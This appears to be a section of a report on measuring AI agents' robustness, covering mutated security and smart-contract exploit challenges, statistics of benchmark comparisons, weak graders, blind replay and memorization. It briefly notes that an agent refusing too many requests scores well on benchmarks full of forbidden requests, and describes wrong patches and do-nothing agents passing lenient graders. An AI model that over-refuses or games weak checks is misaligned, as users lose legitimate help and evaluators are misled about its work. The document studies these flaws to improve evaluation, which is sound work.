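### Security challenges with one change and with several

Honarvar and colleagues' results on mutated security challenges show how much the strength of a mutation matters. They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, four of which also ran with a high reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 24 versions of the 16 challenges five times, so every row below except the last is based on 1,040 attempts.

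| Mutation | Success rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.7% to 99.3% |
| New names | 97.3% | 95.8% to 98.9% |
| Added comments | 97.0% | 95.1% to 98.9% |
| Added conditionals | 95.1% | 93.0% to 97.2% |
| Added functions | 94.3% | 91.9% to 96.8% |
| Added loops | 88.5% | 85.4% to 91.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% | 58.9% to 69.2% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% | 50.3% to 61.1% |
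| Heavy obfuscation, alone or after other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% | 17.5% to 34.4% |

Most single changes had little effect. Combining the four kinds of addition lowered success by 34 points, twice the 17-point sum of their separate effects. The combined version is about as long as the others, so something about the mixture, rather than its length, makes the code harder to follow.

Renaming also mattered more in complicated code. Renaming alone lowered scores by less than a point, but it lowered them by about 7 points in programs with added loops and 8 points in programs with all four additions. An evaluator who tested only renaming would therefore conclude that names hardly matter. Familiar names may help an agent most when other clues are hard to find.

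Heavy obfuscation had a larger effect than the average suggests. Three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run a program it already has, and nearly every model solved every version of them, often without reading the code. Those three challenges contribute almost 19 percentage points to each average. On the other 13, the success rate under obfuscation was only about 5% to 12%.

High reasoning settings made little difference. They helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and hardly affected Kimi K2.

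### Solvable challenges and a fixed token limit

The near-perfect score on the original challenges is expected, because the researchers kept only those that strong models had reliably solved within 200,000 tokens. Models almost never solved the excluded challenges. The results therefore describe sensitivity on tasks well within the models' abilities. A small complication might lower scores much more on challenges that an agent can only just solve, but the sample included none of these.

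This choice also hides mild sensitivity, because a pass-or-fail score reflects extra work only when the agent runs out of budget. If the agent has budget to spare, a mutation can make it do much more work without changing the result. The models made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges and 8,776 on the versions with all four additions.

In nearly all the failures, the agent ran out of tokens, so the measured degradation depends on the token limit, which was 200,000. Suppose a mutation triples the tokens that an agent needs. A challenge that took 50,000 tokens would now take 150,000, and the agent would still pass, but one that took 80,000 would need 240,000, and the agent would fail. With a limit of 250,000, the agent would pass both and the mutation would seem harmless. The 64.0% is therefore the chance of solving a mutant within 200,000 tokens, and the agents might have solved more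 with a higher limit.

Evaluators can use existing logs to examine how a token limit affects success rates. If an agent doesn't know its limit, a run that succeeded after 120,000 tokens would have failed with a limit of 100,000 and succeeded with any limit above 120,000. Evaluators can therefore calculate success rates for any limit lower than the one they used, and need new runs only for higher limits.

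Mahmud and colleagues also chose tasks that a strong model had already solved, for the same reason. On the full benchmarks, the average degradation could be smaller, because an agent's success rate can't fall on tasks it never solves. It could also be larger if tasks at the edge of an agent's ability are more sensitive.

### Smart contracts and a harmless comparison

In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) mutated security tasks involving smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. They built each task from a publicly documented weakness, reconstructed on an isolated local system. Agents had to find, exploit or repair the weakness. The October 2026 study tested six models in Claude Code on 61 cases. Agents had one session of up to an hour per task and open internet access.

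Each case has five versions. The first is the reconstructed base version. Two others each change a condition the published attack relied on, and a fourth combines both changes. These three still have the weakness, but the published attack no longer works on them without adjustment. The fifth is an *equivalent control*, which changes code that has no bearing on the attack. The published attack must still succeed on the control, so for the exploit task it is close to a meaning-preserving mutation.

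| Model | Repair: base | Repair: equivalent | Repair: combined | Exploit: base | Exploit: equivalent | Exploit: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 52.5% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.3% | 54.1% | 50.8% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.2% | 65.6% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.9% | 45.9% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 47.5% |
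| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.4% | 37.7% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 41.0% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 27.9% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

The combined changes lowered repair success for all six models, by an average of 8.2 points, but raised exploit success for four of them. Every 95% interval for these differences includes zero, so no single model shows a clear effect. The drop in repair success across all six models is stronger evidence, because it would happen less than 2% of the time if the changes had no effect. Repair success was also lower on the combined version than on the equivalent control for every model.

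Average exploit success rose from 41.3% on the base version to 46.2% on the combined version, which includes two changes that should affect the results. It rose nearly as much, to 45.4%, on the equivalent control, whose edit shouldn't matter. Compared with the control, three models did better on the combined version and three did worse.

Results from one run per task can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's exploit success was 13.1 points higher on the equivalent control than on the base version, a difference of eight of 61 cases. With a run variance of 0.1, the difference between two single runs of 61 cases would have a standard error of 5.7 points. The study's six models and three kinds of task allow 18 such comparisons, and chance would produce a gap of at least 13.1 points in one or more of them about a third of the time.

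That high score also affects another result. Peng and colleagues report that one of the single changes lowered DeepSeek's exploit success by 14.8 points relative to the equivalent control, with an interval that excludes zero. The drop was only 1.6 points relative to the base version.

The mutations made published answers less useful for exploits but not for repairs. When the researchers gave two of the models a public answer to the original case, exploit success rose by 33.6 points on the base version but only 9.8 points on the combined version. Repair success rose by 21.3 points on both. A description of the weakness and how to fix it often remained useful after the details of the attack changed.

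Peng and colleagues also conclude that mutation can change which cases an agent solves even when its total rises. Between the base and combined versions, DeepSeek gained 12 exploit cases and lost six, and Qwen3.8-Max gained ten and lost three. But agents also gain and lose tasks when the same tasks are rerun unchanged, as Wu and Lim's baseline did on 15 of 100 tasks. A second session on each base case would have shown how many of these changes to expect without mutation.

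## Comparing sensitivity across kinds of task

Mutations lowered agents' scores by 2.2 points on average in Mahmud and colleagues' code repair tasks and by up to 34 points, before obfuscation, in Honarvar and colleagues' security challenges. The two studies used different mutations, models and scaffolds, so this difference doesn't show that agents are more fragile in security work.

To say that an agent is more fragile in one task family than in another, an evaluator has to compare how much its success drops after mutation in each. The gap between the two drops must be larger than chance can explain, and showing this takes many runs. The mutations must also be about equally strong in both families, and the conclusion shouldn't reverse when the evaluator expresses the drops differently.

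### The same models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in two task families. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models and, according to its summary, *New Paper*, included 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

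One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, files and reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They planned five runs of each task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and then changed the conditions in three ways:

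- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request, imitating hurried users with typos and abbreviations.
- **Format changes.** Dates, field names and similar details appeared in a different style.
- **Faults.** Calls to tools failed at random, for example with a timeout.

The robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The table gives averages over the 15 agents, calculated from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* and *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

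| Change | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Format changes | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Rewording | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Agents tolerated faults better than rewording on both benchmarks. Princeton's *Key Findings* calls this counterintuitive, since rewording is only a superficial change. It also warns that an agent's profile on one benchmark may not hold on another. The table supports this, since GAIA looks more fragile under rewording and τ-bench under format changes.

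Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used a different scaffold for each benchmark, which could explain part of any difference.

### Mutations without a common unit

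Each tool call in this experiment had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode most faults never reach the agent. The software that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls would have a 65% chance of never seeing an error. If the experiment followed this pseudocode, the high fault scores are weak evidence of how well agents cope with failing tools.

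The rewordings varied in strength too. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other rewordings may have lost information. The only automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and versions shorter than ten characters. GAIA's grader requires an exact match, so a correct answer could fail if the rewording dropped an instruction about its format.

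Format changes at "medium" strength differ between the benchmarks. On GAIA, they can put the question in lowercase, add "please" and "thank you", and rewrite dates. On τ-bench, they change the names and structure of the data that the tools return, but not the customer's request. The scores of 0.98 and 0.92 therefore measure responses to different edits.

These edits have no common unit, so ten renamed variables can't be equated with any particular number of reworded sentences. An evaluator could time people on seed tasks and mutants, then choose mutations that add the same proportion, say 10%, to the time people need in each family. However, mutations that add equal work for people may not add equal work for an agent. The evaluator could also test several mutation strengths in each family. If an agent's score drops more in security than in code repair at every strength from mild to severe,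 the conclusion that the agent is more sensitive in security depends less on how the evaluator matched the mutations.

Comparisons within one benchmark avoid some of these problems. GAIA has three difficulty levels, and all three were tested with the same scaffold and procedures for making changes. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness.

### A consistency score that counted only perfect agreement

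The study also scores how consistently an agent gets the same result on unchanged tasks. The formula in the February version had an error that shows how easily such a score can misrepresent a family. For a task with a share q of successes in R runs, it was:

February consistency = 1 − (sample variance) / (q(1 − q))

The sample variance of yes/no results is q(1 − q) × R/(R − 1). Whenever a task has at least one success and one failure, q(1 − q) cancels:

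1 − R/(R − 1) = −1/(R − 1)

With five runs, this is −0.25 regardless of the number of successes, and the researchers' code replaced negative values with 0. Tasks whose runs all agreed scored 1, so the average score was the share of such tasks. In an older copy of Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, every agent's score is a multiple of 1/26, as expected for 26 tasks.

After readers pointed out the mistake, Rabanser and colleagues changed the formula to (2q − 1)², which equals 1 − 4q(1 − q).

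| Result of five runs | February score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 1 |
| Four against one | 0 | 0.36 |
| Three against two | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected score still depends on the number of runs, R. On average, q(1 − q) is w × (R − 1)/R, where w is the run variance, so the expected score is 1 − 4w(R − 1)/R. With w = 0.1, that is 0.73 for three runs, 0.68 for five and 0.60 for a very large number. Princeton defends using q(1 − q) on the grounds that the score should describe the observed runs. But a family with fewer runs per task will look more consistent than one with the same w and more runs. Multiplying q(1 − q) by R/(R − 1) before averaging would remove this bias.

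This matters for the current τ-bench results, which appear to use three runs per task instead of five. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 60.3%, which is 47 of 78 attempts, with three attempts at each of 26 tasks. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the corrected formula again reflects only agreement. GPT-5.2's score of 0.795 corresponds to 20 unanimous tasks and six mixed ones.

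An agent can have high outcome consistency by failing consistently. On GAIA, the weakest agent succeeded on 12.9% of attempts and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that succeeded on 68.5%.

### A capped ratio falls below 1 by chance

Suppose a change has no effect on an agent. Its success rate under the changed conditions will still differ a little from its normal one. About half the time the ratio of the two will be above 1, and the cap will reduce it to 1. The other half of the time it will be below 1 and stay there. The average score is therefore below 1 even though nothing happened. If the uncapped ratio has a standard deviation of s, the expected score is about:

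1 − 0.4 × s

GPT-5.2's six mixed tasks imply a w of about 0.08. The difference between two sets of 78 attempts then has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Dividing this by the success rate of 60.3% gives an s of about 0.07 and an expected score of 0.97. With the same w and success rate, the expected score on GAIA's 165 tasks would be 0.99, so a smaller benchmark makes agents look more fragile.

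The average fault score of 0.97 on τ-bench is therefore no evidence that faults had any effect. Chance also accounts for part of the gap between the two benchmarks' format-change scores, but it can't explain the rewording score of 0.82 on GAIA.

Scores for single agents are much less certain. GPT-5.2's rewording score on τ-bench is 0.87, reflecting a drop from 47 successes to 41. The drop is 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 16.

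Robustness ratios are noisiest for weak agents, because they divide by a low normal success rate. The scores in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are consistent with 16 successes in 78 normal attempts, and 15 after the format changes. Claude 3 Haiku's overall robustness is 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. But GPT-5.5 solved 79.5% of attempts, so it had many more successes to lose.

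### Run variation on GAIA and FRAMES

Chance variation also differs between task families, so enough runs for one may be too few for another. Mustahsan and colleagues compared the three levels of GAIA with 50 questions from FRAMES. They reported the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. The run variance in the table is calculated from their figures. Both models could search the web.

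| Tasks | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: run variance | GPT-5: success | GPT-5: correlation | GPT-5: run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA, level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA, level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

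Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that retrieval tasks like those in FRAMES give results with little noise, while GPT-4o's results on the hardest GAIA questions are mostly random. This difference holds for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5, whose correlation was lower on FRAMES than on any level of GAIA.

GPT-4o's correlation on level 3 is low because its results differed little from question to question, as with Wu and Lim's baseline. The model failed nearly all the level 3 questions, and its run variance was lower there than on the other levels.

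An evaluator planning to compare task families should look at the run variance, w. If w is 0.09 in one family and 0.045 in another, the first needs twice as many runs to reach the same precision, provided both task sets are fixed and equal in size.

### How large a gap must be

Suppose an evaluator takes 25 tasks from each of two families and, for each task, does five seed runs and runs five mutants once each. The variance of an outcome within a task, including differences between mutants, is 0.1.

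1. Each success rate averages 25 × 5 = 125 runs, so its variance is 0.1/125 = 0.0008.
2. A family's drop is the difference between two such rates. Its standard error is √(2 × 0.0008), or 4.0 points.
3. The gap between the two families' drops has a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.0²), or 5.7 points.
4. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 5.7, or about 11 points.

Any gap below about 11 points could therefore be due to chance. The true gap must be about 16 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same reliability would take 5,000 runs instead of 500.

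Evaluators often compare task families by checking each one separately, which doesn't test whether their drops differ. Suppose the drop is 9 points in security (95% interval 1.2 to 16.8) and 5 points in code repair (95% interval −2.8 to 12.8). The difference between the drops is 4 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 15.1, so the data can't show which family is more sensitive to mutation. An evaluator who checked each family separately might conclude that only security is sensitive, because only its interval excludes zero.

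These figures describe only the 50 tasks in the experiment. If the true drop has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, sampling 25 tasks per family adds a standard error of 15/√25 = 3 points to each family's average drop. The margin of error for the gap between families then rises to about 14 points. Unlimited runs on the same tasks would still leave a margin of about 8 points.

Testing more task families makes a misleading gap more likely. If six families were equally sensitive and each measured drop had a standard error of 4 points, the largest and smallest drops would still differ by about 10 points on average.

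Testing two agents on the same mutants partly avoids the problem of mutation strength. If agent X loses 20 points more than agent Y in security, but no more than Y in code repair, harsher security mutations alone are less likely to explain the difference, because both agents faced them. But this comparison combines four drops, so its standard error is 8 points and its margin of error is about 16.

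### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose mutations lower an agent's success rate from 95% to 90% in one family and from 50% to 45% in another. Both drops are 5 points, but they differ on other measures, such as the odds (the number of successes per failure).

| Measure | 95% to 90% | 50% to 45% | More fragile family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Successes retained | 95% | 90% | The one that started at 50% |
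| Increase in failures | 100% | 10% | The one that started at 95% |
| Odds | 19 to 9 | 1 to 0.82 | The one that started at 95% |

The right measure depends on the purpose. Percentage points are the natural measure of practical effect, because a company that handles 1,000 requests of each kind would get 50 extra failures in either family. Odds are more useful for estimating how much harder the mutation made the tasks, because the same added difficulty changes success rates less when they are near 100% or 0%. In a standard logistic model, added difficulty that lowers success from 95% to 90% would lower it from 50% to 32%.

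An average success rate can hide tasks that the agent almost always passes or almost always fails. For example, two families of tasks could both average 50% if the agent has a 50% chance on every task in the first, and a 99% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest in the second. The same added difficulty would lower the first family's average by 18 points but the second's by less than 1. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing seed tasks with similar success rates in both families, based on runs that are separate from the comparison.

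The Princeton results also depend on the choice of measure. Rewording lowered agents' scores by nearly the same number of points on both benchmarks, an average of about 7.7 on GAIA and 6.5 on τ-bench. The difference looks larger as a share of original successes, of which agents kept an average of 82% on GAIA and 90% on τ-bench, because they solved fewer GAIA tasks to begin with. GPT-5.2, for example, lost about 9 points on GAIA and 8 on τ-bench, but its rewording score was much lower on GAIA (0.73 against 0.87). The researchers attribute the difference to open-ended web searches, but it may be mostly due to lower starting scores.

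Robot tasks show the same reversal. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested control systems for a simulated two-armed robot. Its mutations keep the goal the same, but many block the original solution or add a tool that only looks useful, so a drop reflects how well a system adapts to a new problem. The success rate of a system built on GPT-6 Astra fell from 35.0% on ten seed tasks to 27.7% on their mutants. The rate for π0, a smaller model trained on human demonstrations, fell from 13.4% to 9.3%. GPT-6 Astra lost more points (7.3 against 4.1) but kept a larger share of its successes (79% against 69%). Its seed result comes from only 100 trials, with a standard error of about 4 points, so even the size of its drop is uncertain.

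Before seeing the results, an evaluator should choose the measure that suits the purpose of the comparison. If one family of tasks does worse in points, ratios and odds, the choice doesn't matter.

### Averages over several families

An average over task families can hide effects in opposite directions. If an agent loses 6 points in code repair and gains 6 in customer service, its average change is zero, even though the mutations changed its score in both. A cap at 1 hides the gain and makes the result harder to interpret.

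Princeton's overall fault score for GPT-5.2 is 0.81, but this is the average of 0.62 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench, so it doesn't represent the agent's result on either benchmark. The other 14 agents all scored at least 0.95 for faults on GAIA. GPT-5.2's low score there could be due to how it works with the scaffold used for GAIA, or to a problem during those runs.

*Hierarchical models* offer a compromise between one average for everything and a separate estimate for each family. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) propose them for AI evaluations in *HiBayES*. For mutation data, such a model could describe each attempt like this:

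log odds of success = family baseline + task difficulty + mutation effect

Seed runs have no mutation effect. For mutants, the effect is a family average plus smaller deviations for the particular task and mutant. The model estimates the average and deviations together, so its intervals can reflect the choice of tasks and mutants as well as chance variation between runs.

It also pulls uncertain family estimates toward the overall average. In a simplified version that works in points, let s be the standard error of a family's drop and g the standard deviation of true drops between families:

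adjusted drop = average drop + g²/(g² + s²) × (family's drop − average drop)

With s = 4 and g = 3, the multiplier is 9/25, or 0.36. Suppose the average drop over many families is 5 points. A family with a measured drop of 9 points gets an adjusted drop of 6.4, and one with a drop of 1 gets 3.6. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to about 3. The adjustment is useful when there are many families, because the largest measured drop is probably partly due to chance.

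The adjustment depends on g, and two families provide only one gap from which to estimate it. The adjusted result would then depend heavily on the evaluator's prior assumption about g, so reporting the plain difference with its interval is clearer. With ten or more families, the data influence the result more.

The model also assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect larger effects in one family than in another. That assumption fails if some families have renamed variables and others have blocked solutions, as in *RoboWits*. The model would pull a large drop on the robot tasks toward the small drops from renaming, even though the mutations did different things. The evaluator could add the type of mutation to the model, but if each family has only one type, no model can separate the effects of family and mutation.

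## Errors that neither control detects

A success rate can hold steady through every rerun and mutation and still be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed this with an agent that gave every customer an empty response. It succeeded on 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%.

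In those 38% of tasks, the customer wants something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so it also passes an agent that never looked anything up. In the retail part, only 6% of tasks have this problem.

Both controls would give the do-nothing agent a perfect result. It gets the same outcome on every run, so its run variance is zero. It ignores the request, so rewording the request can't lower its score. Other meaning-preserving mutations would not help either, because they must leave the grading unchanged, so every mutant has the same faulty grader as its seed task.

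Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised it. *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them based on outside audits. These corrections do not seem to have fixed the do-nothing problem. In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in *Veritas*. The banking tasks first appeared in Sierra's revision, so the airline tasks were probably the revised ones too. Doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 of the 50 airline tasks.

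An evaluator can run a do-nothing agent with almost no effort and report its score beside the others. Fixing the 23 tasks takes more work, because the grader would have to check what the agent told the customer.

### Wrong work that passes every time

Zhang and colleagues also tested near-misses, which they made by taking each task's reference solution and leaving out a step or changing one value slightly, so that it should fail. On 33 other tasks, the grader rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on those tasks.

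Coding and data tasks have similar gaps. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written tests, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of edits at a time from the reference patches. At least one incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. In a data-processing task from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the grader compared five totals but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to, so a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks.

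These wrong solutions were artificial, but real agents also submit wrong work that passes. In March 2026, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, all from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

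For the stronger tests, a language model wrote tests that run code near each fix that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches, then more tests to reject the wrong patches that still passed. This is mutation testing in the older, software-engineering sense.

The task django-10973 changes how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to be text, and the reference patch converts it. The original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed when a new test used a number as the password.

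Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistaken, so the 19.8% is best read as an estimate. The Django issue is a request for a different way of passing the password, and a reviewer could argue that numeric passwords are outside that request. Yu and colleagues had language models loosen any test that seemed tied to the details of the reference patch, but the models could have missed some.

Rerunning the agents would not have revealed the problem. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores on SWE-bench Verified typically varied by about 1.5 points from run to run. Averaging ten runs would reduce that variation to about 0.5 points, but the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points.

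Weak tests also distort comparisons between agents, because they raise some agents' scores more than others'. Under the stronger tests, the leading agent lost 16.6 points, while the second-place agent lost 12.0 and moved into first.

Yu and colleagues released their tests for all 500 tasks, so evaluators can regrade saved patches with them. Terminal-Bench has repaired at least one lenient grader. The grader for a task called overfull-hbox accepted wrong outputs because a broken setup had left it without the correct answer to compare against. Buchanan and colleagues report that the average pass rate on this task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

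### Unclear rules and unrepresentative tasks

A grader can also reject good work every time. In the airline domain, one rule forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, and another lets any customer change cabin. The rules are unclear on whether an agent may upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, but the answer key accepts only one reading.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, depended on gaps like this. Each of three models attempted every task four times. GPT-5 scored 60.0% on all 50 tasks but 64.5% without those seven, while the other two models gained less than one percentage point.

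Reruns gave some warning here. Results on the seven tasks varied 1.62 times as much from run to run as results on the others, perhaps because the models switched between the two readings. But all 12 attempts at one of the seven failed, so a rerun control would have shown no variation on that task.

Sierra's revision changed all seven tasks but left the rules as they were. Two of the tasks involve upgrading a ticket to change the flight. After the revision, one task allows this and the other requires the agent to refuse. Cao argues that one clear sentence in the rules would have settled both.

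A benchmark's tasks may not represent the work an agent will do, even if the rules are clear and the grader is perfect. For example, an agent that refuses too many requests will score well on a benchmark with many forbidden requests, but do much worse at an airline where most requests are allowed. Neither control detects this problem, because neither changes the benchmark's mix of allowed and forbidden requests.

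Sierra's newer tasks show how much the type of work can affect results. In its banking domain, agents have to find the relevant rules among 698 documents instead of receiving them at the start. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of these tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Sierra also tested agents that talk to customers by phone. They solved 26% to 38% of tasks with realistic background noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. The phone agents used different models, so the format doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a company whose customers call in would learn little from mutants of typed conversations and would need a sample of its own calls.

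### Blind replay

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a fault that reruns miss but a suitable mutation exposes. They studied agents that operate a computer or phone by looking at the screen. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a successful run by a leading model, then replayed them with a script of about one megabyte that did not look at the screen.

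| Benchmark | Recorded model | Model's success rate | Blind replay's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can beat the model because it needs only one successful attempt to copy. Suppose the researchers record k attempts at a task that always starts from the same state and responds the same way to the same actions. The script will solve the task if any of the k attempts succeeded, so its expected success rate is the model's pass@k. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, three recorded attempts give the script an expected success rate of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

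On OSWorld, a rerun control would make the script look more reliable than the model, because the same clicks on the same screen nearly always have the same effect. Rewording the tasks would not affect the script's results, since the script doesn't read them. To expose the script, the mutation has to change something it relies on, such as the position of a button.

DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark of 15 mobile apps, varies the data in each app, its visual theme and the screen on which the task begins. With these changes, the script's recorded clicks often missed their targets, but the script still succeeded on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

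The three benchmarks contain different tasks, so a replay on DigiWorld with nothing varied would make the comparison cleaner. The experiment shows that an agent with the right sequence of clicks could match Claude Opus 4.6's score without understanding anything on the screen, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized OSWorld.

### Memorized answers

Evaluators often use mutations to test whether a model has memorized a benchmark, but the success rate can also drop because the mutations make the tasks harder or more distracting.

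A score that doesn't drop on the mutants is also inconclusive. If a model has memorized the three-line method that solves django-9296, it can write that method from memory on every mutant and pass, because renaming local variables elsewhere in Django doesn't affect the method.

New tasks can help to separate memory from the other explanations. The evaluator applies the same mutations to tasks that were public before the model's training and to tasks that people wrote afterward. The results might look like this:

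| Tasks | Success on seed tasks | Success on mutants | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public before training | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Written after training | 55% | 51% | 4 |

The model can't have memorized the new tasks, so their 4-point drop must come from added difficulty or distraction. If the mutations make the old tasks harder by the same amount, memorization accounts for the other 6 points of their drop.

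This comparison needs a lot of data. With 28 tasks in each group, and 20 seed runs and 20 mutants per task, each drop would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, as in the earlier example. The 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. A similar comparison by Chen and colleagues was also inconclusive, because their model solved so few of the new tasks.

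Other comparisons can distinguish difficulty from distraction. If the mutants just take more work, a larger token budget should shrink the drop in score. If decoys are distracting the agent, they should lower its score more than the same amount of plainly unrelated code would.

The evaluator can detect a memorized solution that still works on the mutants by changing the task so that the solution becomes wrong. For django-9296, the evaluator could ask for a loop that goes through the pages from last to first, and change the tests to match. An agent that still writes the original method may be reciting it, or may have read the request carelessly, so the evaluator should also make similar changes to new tasks and see how often the agent ignores them.

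An evaluator can also cause memorization deliberately by training an open model on the solutions to the seed tasks. If the model's score drops no more on the mutants than the score of a copy without that training, the mutations can't detect this kind of memorization.

### Damaging the agent on purpose

Training a model on the answers is an example of a *positive control*, a test on a case where the evaluator knows that the effect is present. A positive control can also test a whole benchmark. The evaluator weakens the agent, for instance by removing a tool, and checks whether its score falls. Reruns and meaning-preserving mutations instead test whether a score stays the same when it should.

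In November 2026, *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* reported on seven defects planted in an airline agent on τ²-bench. The defects included a deleted rule about cancellations, a missing cancellation tool, and an instruction to transfer every customer to a human. A defect counted as detected if the success rate fell by more than 10 points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero.

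The benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven defects. A set of 90 tasks that a language model generated from the airline's rules detected one, the instruction to transfer every customer, which lowered the score by 14 points.

Without its cancellation tool, the agent did slightly better, passing 27 of the 50 hand-written tasks instead of 25. The benchmark could hardly have detected this defect. If the intact agent passes b tasks that need the missing tool, and the benchmark has N tasks, removing the tool can lower the success rate by at most:

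largest possible drop = b / N

Here b was 3 and N was 50, so the largest possible drop was 6 points, below the 10-point threshold. The damaged agent failed all three tasks, but its results on other tasks happened to improve by more than it lost on those three.

Even 6 points was too high an estimate. In a follow-up, both versions of the agent ran three more times on each of the seven tasks that involve cancellations. The damaged agent passed none of its 21 runs. The intact agent passed three, all on the same task, so its first-run passes on two other tasks were probably lucky. Since the intact agent reliably passed only one of these tasks, the damage could lower the benchmark score by about 2 points.

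Positive controls therefore need reruns too. The 95% intervals for the hand-written tasks extended about 15 points either way. If most of that uncertainty came from chance differences between runs, detecting a 6-point drop with 80% probability would take about 13 runs of each version, and detecting a 2-point drop would take more than 100. Scoring the cancellation tasks separately would take far fewer runs.

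More runs would not have fixed the grading on the hand-written tasks. The instruction to transfer every customer raised the share of conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%, yet the score on these tasks rose by 2 points. Transferring a customer leaves the database unchanged, which is enough to pass many of these tasks and is also why the do-nothing agent scored 38%. On the generated tasks, which a language model graded by reading the conversations, the score fell by 22 points.

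A change meant to introduce a defect can also be harmless. Deleting the cancellation rule raised the agent's score by 31 points on the 13 tasks that involved it, because the original agent had applied the rule too strictly. An evaluator should confirm that a change does harm before blaming the benchmark for missing it.

### Permission faults

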